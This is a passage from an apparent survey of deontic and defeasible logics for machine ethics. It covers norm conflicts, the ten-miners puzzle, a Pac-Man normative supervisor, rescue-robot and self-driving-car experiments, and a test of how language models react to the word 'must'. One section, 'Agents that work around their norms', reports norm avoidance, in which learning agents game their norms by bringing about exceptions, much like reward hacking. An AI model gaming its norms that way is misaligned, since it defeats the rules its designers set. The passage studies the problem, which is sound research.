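Many conflicts arise because people change their minds or add exceptions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, give the example of a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." Designers of multi-agent systems commonly resolve such conflicts in favor of the most specific norm, the most recent norm, or the norm from the highest authority. Olson and colleagues derive the preference for the most recent norm from their logic and call the preference for the most specific norm a red herring.

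They keep SDL's inheritance rule and use it to find conflicts. A duty passes upwards to more general acts, so someone who must help cook vegetables must also cook. A prohibition passes downwards to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. These inferences are defaults that a later contradictory statement can defeat.

Suppose the sister says "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning." The specific prohibition seems to win on Monday morning. But the duty to cook never required cooking vegetables, because another dish would fulfil it, so there was no conflict to resolve. In a real conflict the order of the statements matters:

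| First statement | Second statement | Helping to cook vegetables on Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot cook vegetables on Monday | You must help cook vegetables in the morning | obligatory |
| You must help cook vegetables on Monday | You cannot cook vegetables in the morning | forbidden |

The instruction to help is more specific in both rows, but it takes precedence only when it comes later, so specificity does not decide these conflicts.

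The argument is convincing when one *act* is more specific than another, but less so when one *situation* is, because the calculus gives precedence to the later statement there too. Suppose a hospital tells its care robot on Monday to enter a patient's room if the patient calls, and on Tuesday tells it not to enter patients' rooms. Under the calculus, Tuesday's general rule cancels Monday's exception, so the robot ignores calls for help. Most people would assume that the exception still held. Specificity looks like a useful guide to what the hospital meant, even if it isn't a principle of logic.

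Olson and colleagues support the calculus with proofs. They were still implementing it in 2024 and had no test results to report. They assume that speakers mean what they say and leave conflicts between different people's norms to later work.

### Rescue robots that depart from their orders

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) reports experiments with a simulated rescue vehicle. The vehicle has orders to save one particular victim but may come across others on the way. It also has a norm against entering hazardous areas. The experiments compare five agents that have the same planning abilities but different rules for departing from the plan.

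Each agent ran on the same 1,000 random maps, with five victims on each. A victim died unless the vehicle arrived within 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two people. In one version of the experiment, entering a hazardous square took extra time. The table shows the version without that delay, in which hazards mattered only because of the norm.

| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
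|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 51% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It saved more people per map on average than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.54 compared with 1.36), even though it put its assignment first. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making, and that adding rules to a calculation of benefits doesn't provide it.

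The comparison is rather unfair to utilitarianism. The utilitarian agent compares its current situation with the one just after it picks up the extra victim, and doesn't consider whether the detour will cause the assigned victim to die later. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would count that death. Both agents that rely on this calculation may therefore do poorly because they are short-sighted, not because they lack commitment.

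The norm against hazards also prevented many rescues. When hazards did not slow the agents down, the amoral agent drove through them and saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents broke no norms but failed to save almost one in five. Many people would want the norm to yield when a life was at stake, as a lower-priority defeasible rule would. The dutiful agent has priorities, but the programmers fixed them in advance: first avoid hazards, then save the assigned victim, then help others.

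### Settling conflicts by law

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues that machine designers should not set such priorities. Wright begins with an online experiment that asked millions of people what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and it had to kill someone. Most respondents would have it kill one person to save five, and most preferred to spare the young over the old, the fit over the overweight and people of high status over those of low status. Wright considers these answers largely irrelevant. Wright follows Kant in separating duties of justice, which a state may enforce, from duties of ethics, which it may not, and proposes that machines follow the duties of justice when duties conflict.

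For Kant, an action is just if it is compatible with everyone else's equal freedom under a universal law. Wright takes this to mean that a legal system *ought* to be consistent. If two strict legal duties conflict, he sees a defect in the law rather than a dilemma in which the driver of the car is doomed to break one of them. Public institutions have to revise the law until the duties fit together. Axiom D, which rules out conflicts as a matter of logic in SDL, becomes for Wright a standard that lawmakers have to meet.

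Wright proposes implementing this with answer set programming, whose nonmonotonic rules can withdraw one of the conflicting duties and leave a consistent set. Wright also criticises two earlier logic programs for neglecting the distinction between justice and ethics. One is about a conflict between truthfulness and philanthropy, and the other is about trolley problems.

The proposal is attractive because legal duties concern outward behaviour, so a programmer can specify them without describing anyone's motives, and because a manufacturer has to obey the law anyway. But consistency alone doesn't decide what the car should do, since a law requiring it to swerve towards the one person and a law forbidding this would each be consistent. Wright adds the Kantian test that everyone could possibly consent to the law, but more than one law may pass that too. Legislators or judges therefore have to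 choose one first. Otherwise, the programmer has two acceptable answers and no way to rank them.

Many moral conflicts also fall outside the law. A promise of lunch is not a contract, so no court will decide between Ann and Ben. A designer who wants a household robot to keep such promises still has to decide which one it should break when two conflict.

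## What an agent ought to do when it does not know the facts

Defeasible logic deals with missing information by presuming that a case is normal. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's vaccination program, for example, concluded that Ms L. ought to get vaccinated without any information about her health. But an agent may also have to take account of the fact that it doesn't know something, or weigh how likely each possibility is. Defeasible logic does neither, although its supporters often treat incomplete knowledge as its special subject.

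Defeasible presumptions may not be enough to guide an agent that does not know the facts. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) points out that a driver ought not to speed through a blind junction, even though there is very probably no car coming. Suppose a delivery robot has the defeasible rules "junctions are presumably clear" and "if the junction is clear, the robot ought to keep up its speed". At a blind junction, its program derives a duty to keep up its speed. The proof test distinguishes certain conclusions from presumptive ones, but a presumption triggers the next defeasible rule just as a fact would. The designer might want a separate rule for when the robot does not know whether the junction is clear, but in the basic logic a rule's premises can describe only the road, not the robot's knowledge of it.

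A defeasible rule also doesn't include how likely its conclusion is or how bad a mistake would be. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that the driver's duty would change if the hazard were a mud puddle. Suppose something is in the way one time in 1,000, and slowing down is a loss of 1 unit. If a collision is a loss of 100,000 units, driving on has an expected loss of 100, so the robot ought to slow down. If hitting a puddle is a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 0.01, so the robot ought to drive on. The outcomes have the same probabilities and the same order from best to worst in both cases, so a ranking of outcomes can't distinguish them.

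### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane's main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is rising. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

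| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, given the facts, but they ought to block neither, given their information. They can't reach the second conclusion by asking which action is most likely to be best given the facts, because blocking neither is certain not to be the best action.

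Plain conditional reasoning gives a different answer:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The miners are in A or in B. | Premise |
| 2 | If they are in A, we ought to block A. | Premise |
| 3 | If they are in B, we ought to block B. | Premise |
| 4 | Suppose they are in A. Then we ought to block A. | Line 2, by modus ponens |
| 5 | Suppose they are in B. Then we ought to block B. | Line 3, by modus ponens |
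| 6 | We ought to block A, or we ought to block B. | Lines 1, 4 and 5 |

In standard deontic logic (SDL), line 6 contradicts the duty to block neither shaft. The same premises also imply that the miners are not in A. Since the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, it is not the case that they ought to block A, and the conclusion follows by line 2. But nobody can find out where the miners are by reasoning about the rescuers' duties.

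Defeasible deontic logic avoids the contradiction because a rule applies only when the program can prove its premises, and here it can't prove either location. The designer can derive the right duty by adding "block neither" as a default and giving priority to the rules for known locations. These rules work only because the designer has already compared the nine miners saved by blocking neither shaft with the five saved on average by blocking one. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, the same rules would still produce "block neither", which would be the wrong answer.

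Adding a presumption could also make things worse. Suppose the designer adds that the miners usually work in A. The program then presumes that they are there and derives a duty to block A, whether "usually" means 60% of the time or 99%. Blocking A saves more miners on average than blocking neither shaft only if the probability that they are in A is above 90%, and at 60% it saves an average of six.

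### Rankings that change with information

Not all the repairs for Chisholm's paradox work here. One puts the operator outside the conditional, so that line 2 becomes "it ought to be that if the miners are in A, we block A". Line 6 no longer follows, but Kolodny and MacFarlane show that a similar argument is still valid. It uses the usual assumption in deontic logic that the acceptable worlds are among those the rescuers consider possible. The miners are in A or B in all of those possible worlds, and in every acceptable one the rescuers block the shaft that the miners are in. It follows that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

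If the ranking of worlds is fixed, conditional obligations also imply that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, because in the best worlds they guess the right shaft and all ten miners survive. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the ranking has to depend on information. While the rescuers don't know where the miners are, a world with both shafts open ranks above one in which they block A. Once they learn that the miners are in A, the order reverses.

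Kolodny and MacFarlane also reject modus ponens for "if" in ordinary English. On their account, line 2 is true because blocking A would be right if the rescuers' information included the fact that the miners are in A. Supposing that the miners are in A doesn't give the rescuers that information, so line 4 doesn't follow. The inference is safe when the agent knows the condition is true, or when the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information, as in "if the miners are in shaft A, they have a jackhammer".

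Other philosophers dispute this diagnosis. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens, and Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, calls rejecting it "orthogonal" to the puzzle. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) rejects modus ponens but tries to explain the puzzle with a more conventional account of meaning. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, as long as the machine applies a conditional duty only when it knows the condition is true, not when it merely supposes so.

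Another response is to distinguish an objective "ought", based on all the facts, from a subjective one, based on the agent's information. Lines 2 and 3 are then objective and the duty to block neither shaft is subjective, so there is no contradiction. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this distinction fails to make sense of advice. If someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A", she is disagreeing with them, but on this view she and the rescuers are using "ought" in different senses.

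They add that two kinds of "ought" would not be enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the flow of the water better than the rescuers do. She knows that if the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft, so nine miners will survive whichever shaft they are in. Each of the other actions will save either all the miners or none. She should recommend blocking A, even though that isn't the best action given all the facts or given what the rescuers know. A program can handle such cases by attaching each "ought" to a particular body of information, but its users then have to know whose information it is using.

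### Obligations from expected value

The logic of agency that Bringsjord and colleagues used for their hospital robots compares actions by dominance. If the rescuers apply this test to the two possible locations, no action is at least as good as another in both columns of the table, so all three are optimal and the rescuers have no duty to choose any particular one. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) adds a knowledge operator to this kind of logic and has separate operators for objective and subjective obligation. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) also takes likelihood into account.

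Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic, from May 2026, derives the duty to block neither shaft in four steps:

1. Give each possible world a number for how desirable it is. Here this is the number of miners saved.
2. For each action, keep the worlds that could result from it.
3. Average the numbers over the worlds that the agent considers possible after the action.
4. The agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average.

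Blocking A leaves one world with a value of 10 and one with a value of 0, so its average is 5. Blocking neither leaves two worlds with a value of 9, so its average is 9. The average treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to later work. A designer might represent unequal probabilities by copying worlds. If the miners are in A with a probability of 95%, the designer could use nineteen copies of the world where they are in A and one of the world where they are in B, which gives blocking A an average of 9.5.

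The logic can also represent one agent's duty to inform another. In Cignarale's hospital example, Alice must choose between two drugs. One almost always works but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time. Alice doesn't know that the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 for her and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany does know. If Bethany tells her, the first drug's value falls to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

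One of the published axioms seems to conflict with the definition of obligation. Duties in this logic have the form "the agent ought to do α under the condition φ", where φ has to be true after the action. By the axiom, an agent that can do α ought to do it under the condition not-φ exactly when it has no duty to do it under the condition φ. But blocking A doesn't have the highest average, so by the definition the rescuers have no duty to block A under any condition. Because they have no such duty under φ, the axiom would give them one under not-φ. Limiting the axiom to actions with the highest average would fix this. As printed, the axiom could lead a theorem prover to the wrong answer about the miners.

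### Norms that depend on beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni add a belief operator that can appear in the conditions of norms. They discuss a car that ought to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, although there may be a cyclist on its right. A designer can forbid the car to move right either if it *believes* a cyclist is there or if it *cannot rule one out*. If the car has no idea whether a cyclist is there, only the second prohibition applies.

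The agent minimises the total weight of its violations. In one version of the example, failing to make way for the emergency vehicle adds 1 to this total, and moving right when a cyclist is there adds 2.

| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Objective* optimisation uses the actual facts, so the car ought to move right if there is no cyclist. *Subjective* optimisation uses the worst case compatible with the car's beliefs, so a car that doesn't know whether there is a cyclist ought not to move right. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possible situations may not be equally likely, whereas Cignarale assumes they are.

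The worst-case method also gives the right answer for the miners, since blocking neither shaft kills at most one miner and blocking either could kill ten. But it gives the same answer even when the rescuers are 99% sure that the miners are in A, although blocking A would save an average of 9.9 miners. The method takes into account which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a decision's subjective cost always equals its objective cost if the problem is *local* and *truthful*. In a local problem, the conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about which norms exist and whether each required or forbidden thing is the case, except for matters it decides itself. In a truthful problem, any beliefs the agent has about things outside its control are correct, though it may lack beliefs about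 some facts. The proof also assumes that every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms.

Rewriting the car's norms makes its problem local. The car ought to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it ought not to move right if it can't rule one out. Under these norms, a car that is unsure violates nothing by not moving right, even if there is no cyclist. The two perspectives agree because the new norms require less of the car, but the emergency vehicle still has to wait.

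Such norms could also reward ignorance, since a car that never checks for cyclists never has to make way for them. The obvious remedy would be a duty to check, but the framework fixes the car's beliefs about its surroundings before the car chooses, so checking can't change what it ought to do next.

Locality makes the computation easier. An agent can translate a local problem into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a standard task in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and minimize the total weight of the others it breaks. Each possible violation becomes a breakable constraint with the same weight as the norm. The translation takes polynomial time, and the solver's best answers are exactly the subjectively optimal decisions. If the problem is also truthful, they are objectively optimal too. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so there are no measurements of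 how well it works on large rulebooks.

### Exceptions without a defeasible logic

The simulation that Libal, Pascucci and colleagues, in *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, published in 2020 uses an operator for knowledge and another for obligation in an ordinary monotonic logic. It nevertheless withdraws duties when the agent learns about an exception. The procedure has four steps:

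1. Record what the agent knows, such as that there are goats on its land.
2. Add what follows from the meanings of the terms, such as that there are animals on the land.
3. For every remaining statement, add that the agent doesn't know whether it is true.
4. Apply the norms by ordinary deduction.

In one example, landowners ought not to enclose their land. Those with animals ought to build a fence, but those with goats ought not to. If there is a fence, it ought to be white.

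| What the owner knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | She ought not to enclose the land |
| There are animals | She ought to build a fence |
| There are goats | She ought not to build a fence |
| There are goats and a fence | She must pay a €100 fine, and the fence ought to be white |

Step 4 is monotonic, but step 3 is not. Once the owner learns that there are animals, the program no longer adds the premise that she doesn't know of any, so the duty not to enclose the land, which depended on that premise, no longer follows. Libal and colleagues observe that adding a fact can remove a conclusion, but adding a norm never does if the description of the case stays the same.

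The designer therefore has to write exceptions into the norms themselves. The general ban applies only if the owner doesn't know of any animals and doesn't know whether the land is already enclosed. If the authorities later require owners to enclose land beside a motorway and nobody rewrites the ban, these owners may have both a duty to enclose the land and a duty not to. In this logic, every statement follows from that contradiction. In defeasible logic, the designer could leave the ban unchanged and add a stronger rule for land beside a motorway.

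The simulation also has trouble with violations. Libal and colleagues report that only the fine follows in the last row, although their rule about white fences applies as well. The duty not to build a fence has disappeared, because it applies only while the owner doesn't know whether there is a fence. Their definition counts a norm as violated only if its condition holds and the agent knows that the forbidden thing has happened. The norm about goats can never meet both requirements, so the program imposes a fine but cannot identify the violation. Removing the condition about the fence would restore the duty, but the program would then require both that there be no fence and that the fence be white. This becomes a contradiction like Chisholm's if the program also infers that a white fence is a fence.

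The simulation shows that a machine can handle exceptions without special inference rules for defeasible reasoning. It still has to draw conclusions from missing information and give them up later, which step 3 does before the deduction begins. Defeasible logic is more convenient when conclusions depend on a chain of presumptions. In the simulation, whatever the agent knows is true, and its norms support conclusions only about duties, permissions and fines, so the agent can't presume that anaemia has confused Mrs A. and then use that presumption in several other rules. The designer would have to write the evidence of confusion, and the exception for a living will, into every norm that depends on her state of mind.

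## Tests on learning agents, vehicles and language models

In the written cases of the miners, the care robot and Mrs A., someone has already described the situation in the words that the rules use. A running system has to recognise the situation itself and may also have to learn the effects of its actions. Researchers have tried versions of these logics on game-playing programs and on a model of a self-driving car. They have also tested whether language models can tell an obligation from a sentence that merely contains the word "must".

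### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while and he can eat them for extra points. Since at least 2019, researchers have used a "vegan" version in which a norm forbids him from eating ghosts, so obeying it means forgoing those points.

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori tested a *normative supervisor* on this game in 2021. As Neufeld describes it, the supervisor is a separate program that checks the agent's options before each move. It translates the current facts and the rulebook into defeasible deontic logic, runs the theorem prover SPINdle on the result, and removes every action that the rules forbid. The agent then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected score. If every action breaks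 a rule, the supervisor recommends the one that violates the least of the rulebook.

The supervisor needs only the facts that hold now, so a designer can attach it to an agent that has no model of its surroundings. But because it uses only those facts, it can't warn the agent about a violation several moves ahead. Neufeld compares this to a car that doesn't detect that a road crosses private land until it reaches the boundary and has to turn back.

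In 2022 Neufeld used the same reasoner to train the agent. The agent can choose any action, but it receives a penalty whenever the reasoner proves from the rules that the action is forbidden. For each action in each situation, it learns to estimate the future score and the future penalties. Neufeld tried two ways of combining these estimates. One multiplies the penalties by a weight and adds them to the score. The other keeps only the actions with the smallest expected penalties and picks the one with the highest expected score.

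Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies minimise violations, since doubling every penalty doubles every strategy's total and leaves the strategies in the same order. The designer can therefore choose any penalty size with the second method. With the first, doubling the penalties has the same effect as doubling the weight, so the designer still has to find a weight large enough to stop the agent from trading violations for points.

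The first experiment used a maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost, which moved at random. Winning brought 500 points and eating the scared ghost brought 200. The rulebook required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The baseline was an ordinary learning agent with no norms. Both ways of combining score and penalties gave identical results, so they share the rows for the norm-trained agent.

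| Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-trained | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Baseline | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-trained | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the baseline agent from eating ghosts but ruined its play, presumably because the agent had learned to rely on eating them. Training with penalties lowered the score very little, but the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Combining the supervisor with penalty training worked best. The single violation in 1,000 games was an accident, in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

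The supervisor removed nearly all of the norm-trained agent's violations, so most of them must have been avoidable. Neufeld's theorem is about strategies that minimise violations, and the agent had evidently not learned one after 9,000 training games.

Neufeld then used a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one. There were too many situations for the agent to learn about each separately, so it judged them by a few features, such as the number of ghosts one step away. The baseline agent ate 1.67 ghosts per game. Training with the weighted sum reduced this to 0.034, supervision alone to 0.043 and both together to 0.021. These three results differ by at most 22 ghosts per 1,000 games, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The method that puts compliance strictly first failed because Pac-Man stayed in his starting square, where he could not break a rule. Giving prohibitions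 strict priority may produce an idle machine unless the rulebook also contains duties to act.

Neufeld also tested an exception by adding an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost without changing the other rules. In the small maze, the trained agents went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the baseline. In the larger maze, the permission at first had no effect on the trained agent. The reasoner could distinguish blue ghosts from orange ones, but the agent's features did not record colour. After Neufeld gave the agent separate features for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

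Broken obligations are a bigger problem for this method. Suppose a robot ought to give a patient her medicine and, if it doesn't, ought to call a nurse. It could also do nothing. The rulebook includes strict rules that allow the robot only one action at a time, so the program infers from the duty to give the medicine that the robot ought neither to call the nurse nor to do nothing. Neufeld explains that these strict rules defeat the duty to call the nurse, so the robot receives the same penalty for calling her as for doing nothing. Defeasible deontic logic did well in the care robot example because it could represent a response to a breach, and this implementation loses that advantage. Neufeld suggests that graded penalties might help.

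The experiments show that a learning agent can work with a defeasible reasoner and that its behaviour changes with the rules, but not that the agent needs such a reasoner. Neufeld acknowledges that the rules about benevolence produce the same behaviour as the plain "vegan" rule, which a programmer could write in one line. None of the agents in the comparison used a simpler rule system.

### Agents that work around their norms

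*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds partly on Neufeld's training method. It presents an agent called π-NoCCHIO, whose supervisor consults several advisers, programs that represent people with a stake in the agent's behaviour. These people may disagree. For each norm, such as a ban on speeding, the supervisor builds a graph of arguments that attack one another. One argument can make the norm inapplicable, and another can defeat that argument and bring the norm back into force. The process is nonmonotonic, like defeasible logic, but it can also show whose argument prevailed. The experiments tracked the agent's reward and norm violations as it trained on several versions of a simulated taxi task.

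The thesis also investigates *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to game its norms, much as it may learn to collect reward without doing what its designer wanted. The test scenarios vary whether the agent or an outside event defeats the norm, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without violating a norm. The woman who left her coffee machine on so that she could leave a party was avoiding a norm.

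Norm avoidance is a particular danger for defeasible norms, because an agent that searches for reward may discover that it can bring about an exception. Neufeld's 2022 method would not discourage this, since an overridden norm carries no penalty. Neufeld distinguishes a driver who speeds because their child is dying from an agent whose own actions have left it unable to obey every norm. Only the second should be punished, but the method cannot tell them apart. Rules without exceptions are harder to exploit in this way, but they would wrongly forbid the driver with the dying child from speeding.

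### Learning within the limits of a duty

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a different logic. It is a version of the logic of agency that Bringsjord and colleagues chose for their hospital, with expected value in place of dominance. The content of a duty can include a probability, as in "with a probability of at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches the goal and avoids the pit". The agent's mission is separate and takes the form of a numerical reward. The algorithm looks for the strategy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the duty:

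1. Find any strategy that satisfies the duty.
2. Take one state at a time and list the actions there that keep the probability of success at or above the required level.
3. Switch to the listed action with the highest expected reward, if it is an improvement.
4. Stop when a pass through all the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas tested this on two small simulated worlds, one with four states and one with six. They found the best permitted strategy by trying every one, and used it as a baseline.

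| World | Duty | Required probability | Did the algorithm find the best strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Reach a target | 0.4 | yes |
| Four states | Reach a target without first entering a certain state | 0.56 | yes |
| Six states | Reach a target | 0.3 | no |
| Six states | Reach a target without first entering a hazard | 0.85 | no |

In the six-state world, the algorithm got stuck on strategies that no single change could improve, although better ones existed. Trying random actions helped, but even at the best setting for the hazard duty, only 42 of 100 runs found the best strategy. The baseline method always finds the best strategy in a world this small, but the number of strategies grows so quickly with the size of the world that the method would be useless in a large one.

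The published check in step 2 does not prevent the algorithm from adopting a strategy that breaks the duty, although Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that this never happens. Suppose a robot must deliver medicine with a probability of at least 40%, but reaches the patient's corridor only half the time because of an unreliable lift. From the corridor, a slow route always succeeds, while a route that earns more reward succeeds 45% of the time. The second route passes the check because 45% is above 40%, but it cuts the overall probability of delivery from 50% to 22.5%. Checking the probability from the starting state after each change would fix this.

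The experiments also provide little evidence on whether a machine needs an obligation operator, since the algorithm does not use one. In the underlying logic, an agent ought to do whatever maximises some value, so every duty requires a second, "deontic" reward. Makarova and Abbas never specify that reward, and concede that it may be unnecessary once a formula expresses the duty directly. The program treats the duty as a limit on acceptable strategies, much like one of Kowalski and Satoh's goals with no "or else" attached. Makarova and Abbas also describe a home care robot that should give medication after breakfast except on fasting days, but none of the four duties tested contains such an exception.

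### Checking what a self-driving car ought to do

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied the original dominance version of the logic to vehicles. They began with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, six rules from Intel's Mobileye division that are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Two of the rules, on areas with limited visibility and on avoiding accidents where possible, were too vague to formalise.

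Formalising the other rules revealed choices that are easy to miss in English. One rule says that right of way is given, not taken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this as a duty not to proceed unless all the other cars have given way. But a car sliding through a junction on a wet road can't help proceeding, so the formula can be satisfied only if the other cars give way, and the sliding car would then have a duty to make them do so.

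They therefore rewrote the duty as "if the car does not have right of way, it does not proceed". But in classical logic, this is equivalent to "either the car has right of way or it does not proceed", so the sliding car still has a duty to ensure that it has right of way. A conditional obligation, which compares only the futures in which the car lacks right of way, would avoid this. A similar difficulty arises in Chisholm's paradox, where the position of the "if" also mattered.

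Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules themselves, under which a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. They argue that this allows a car to facilitate a crash between two others, for example by startling a driver with a sudden lane change. The objection is reasonable, but the logic captures it poorly, because a car "sees to it" that a crash happens only if its action guarantees the crash whatever the other drivers do, and a sudden lane change rarely does that.

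They then wrote the first *model checker* for this logic. A model checker is a program that checks whether a system has a given property, using a description of the system's states and possible transitions. Here the transitions have numerical weights, which combine to give each possible future a value. The program calculates the best and worst values that could follow each action, and discards any action whose best value is lower than the worst value of another. If all the remaining actions guarantee a certain result, the car has an obligation to bring it about, whether or not it does so.

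They tested the program on a published controller for entering and leaving a highway. The controller passed three checks on its mission: it could get onto the highway, it could reach the exit lane within four time steps, and at least one possible future contained no collision. But it had no duty to avoid collisions, except in the state where it had given up trying to enter, because another driver could be reckless and no action by the car alone could guarantee safety.

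That result is strange, because most people think a driver ought to avoid collisions even though nobody can guarantee success. The probabilities in Makarova and Abbas's later version could help, since a car might be able to guarantee a 99% chance of safety.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas next changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. They also tried two sets of weights. The table gives the results for the point where the car is about to join the highway. "Assertive" driving means not deliberately waiting for right of way, and "aggressive" driving means deliberately going ahead without it.

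| Duty or permission | Original controller | Changed model, weights favour yielding | Changed model, weights favour not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| Permission to drive assertively | yes | no | yes |
| Permission to drive aggressively | no | no | yes |

The permission in the first column is trivial. The original controller always waited for right of way at this point, and because it had no alternative, its waiting did not count as deliberate.

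The last two columns differ only in the weights. The car has a duty to be careful if its designer gave yielding a higher value, and permission to push in if its designer favoured pushing in. The program therefore shows what duties a controller's weights imply, which can expose mistakes. For example, an ambulance lost its permission to leave the highway early when the weights favoured cautious cruising. But the program can't determine whether the weights agree with the law or morality. Someone has to write down the duties the car should have, and that list is subject to the warning from Tolmeijer and colleagues about proofs that assume a correct specification.

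The logic also handles broken duties poorly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that a duty to bring something about at the next moment is sure to carry over only if the car takes one of its best actions now. Otherwise the duty may disappear. Each moment's duties depend on the actions available then, so a monitoring program would need its own record of earlier duties to report that the car had broken one.

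### Language models and the word "must"

In all these systems, people had already turned the rules into formulas or numbers. A language model might instead follow rules written in English, or translate them for a reasoning program. To do either, it has to recognise which sentences express obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this ability in seven models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Exaone 3.0. They ran the two GPT models in May 2025. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

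One set of about 445 sentences described everyday acts that nobody is obliged to do, such as "I play with the boy's cars". Park and colleagues added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked the models whether each sentence was "deontic". In a second test, they tried to reduce errors by adding two examples of real obligations and two of false ones to the prompt, such as "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" for a false one, and asking the model to explain its reasoning. The table shows how often six of the models answered yes.

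| Model | First test: plain sentence | First test: with "must" or similar | Second test: with "must" or similar, no remedy | Second test: with "must" or similar and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 84% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 90% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% | 98% | 12% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% | 94% | 47% |

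The paper's abstract states that models judge over 90% of everyday sentences to be obligations when these words are present. In the first test, only the two GPT models do so. The two middle columns should be similar, since neither includes the remedy, but GPT-4o's figure is 98% in one and 62% in the other. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the details of the test.

The remedy reduced the average from 88% to 28%. On a second set of sentences, which did describe obligations, the average stayed at 95%, so the models were not simply saying no to everything. Examples without the request for reasoning were less effective and left the average for everyday sentences at 41%.

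These words also influenced people. Park and colleagues asked 100 participants how strongly a sentence implied an obligation. Adding "must" raised their average rating of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The comparison is rough because the participants' scale started at 1 and GPT-4o's evidently did not, but GPT-4o's ratings still changed far more.

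Some of these answers may not be mistakes. "I must play with the boy's cars" states that there is an obligation, even if there isn't one, just as O p is a formula about obligation whether or not it is true. A model that calls the sentence "deontic" may be classifying its meaning correctly. Park and colleagues also tried a stricter question, whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone then answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". These three models could apparently make the distinction when the question required it, though others still answered yes more often when "must" was present.

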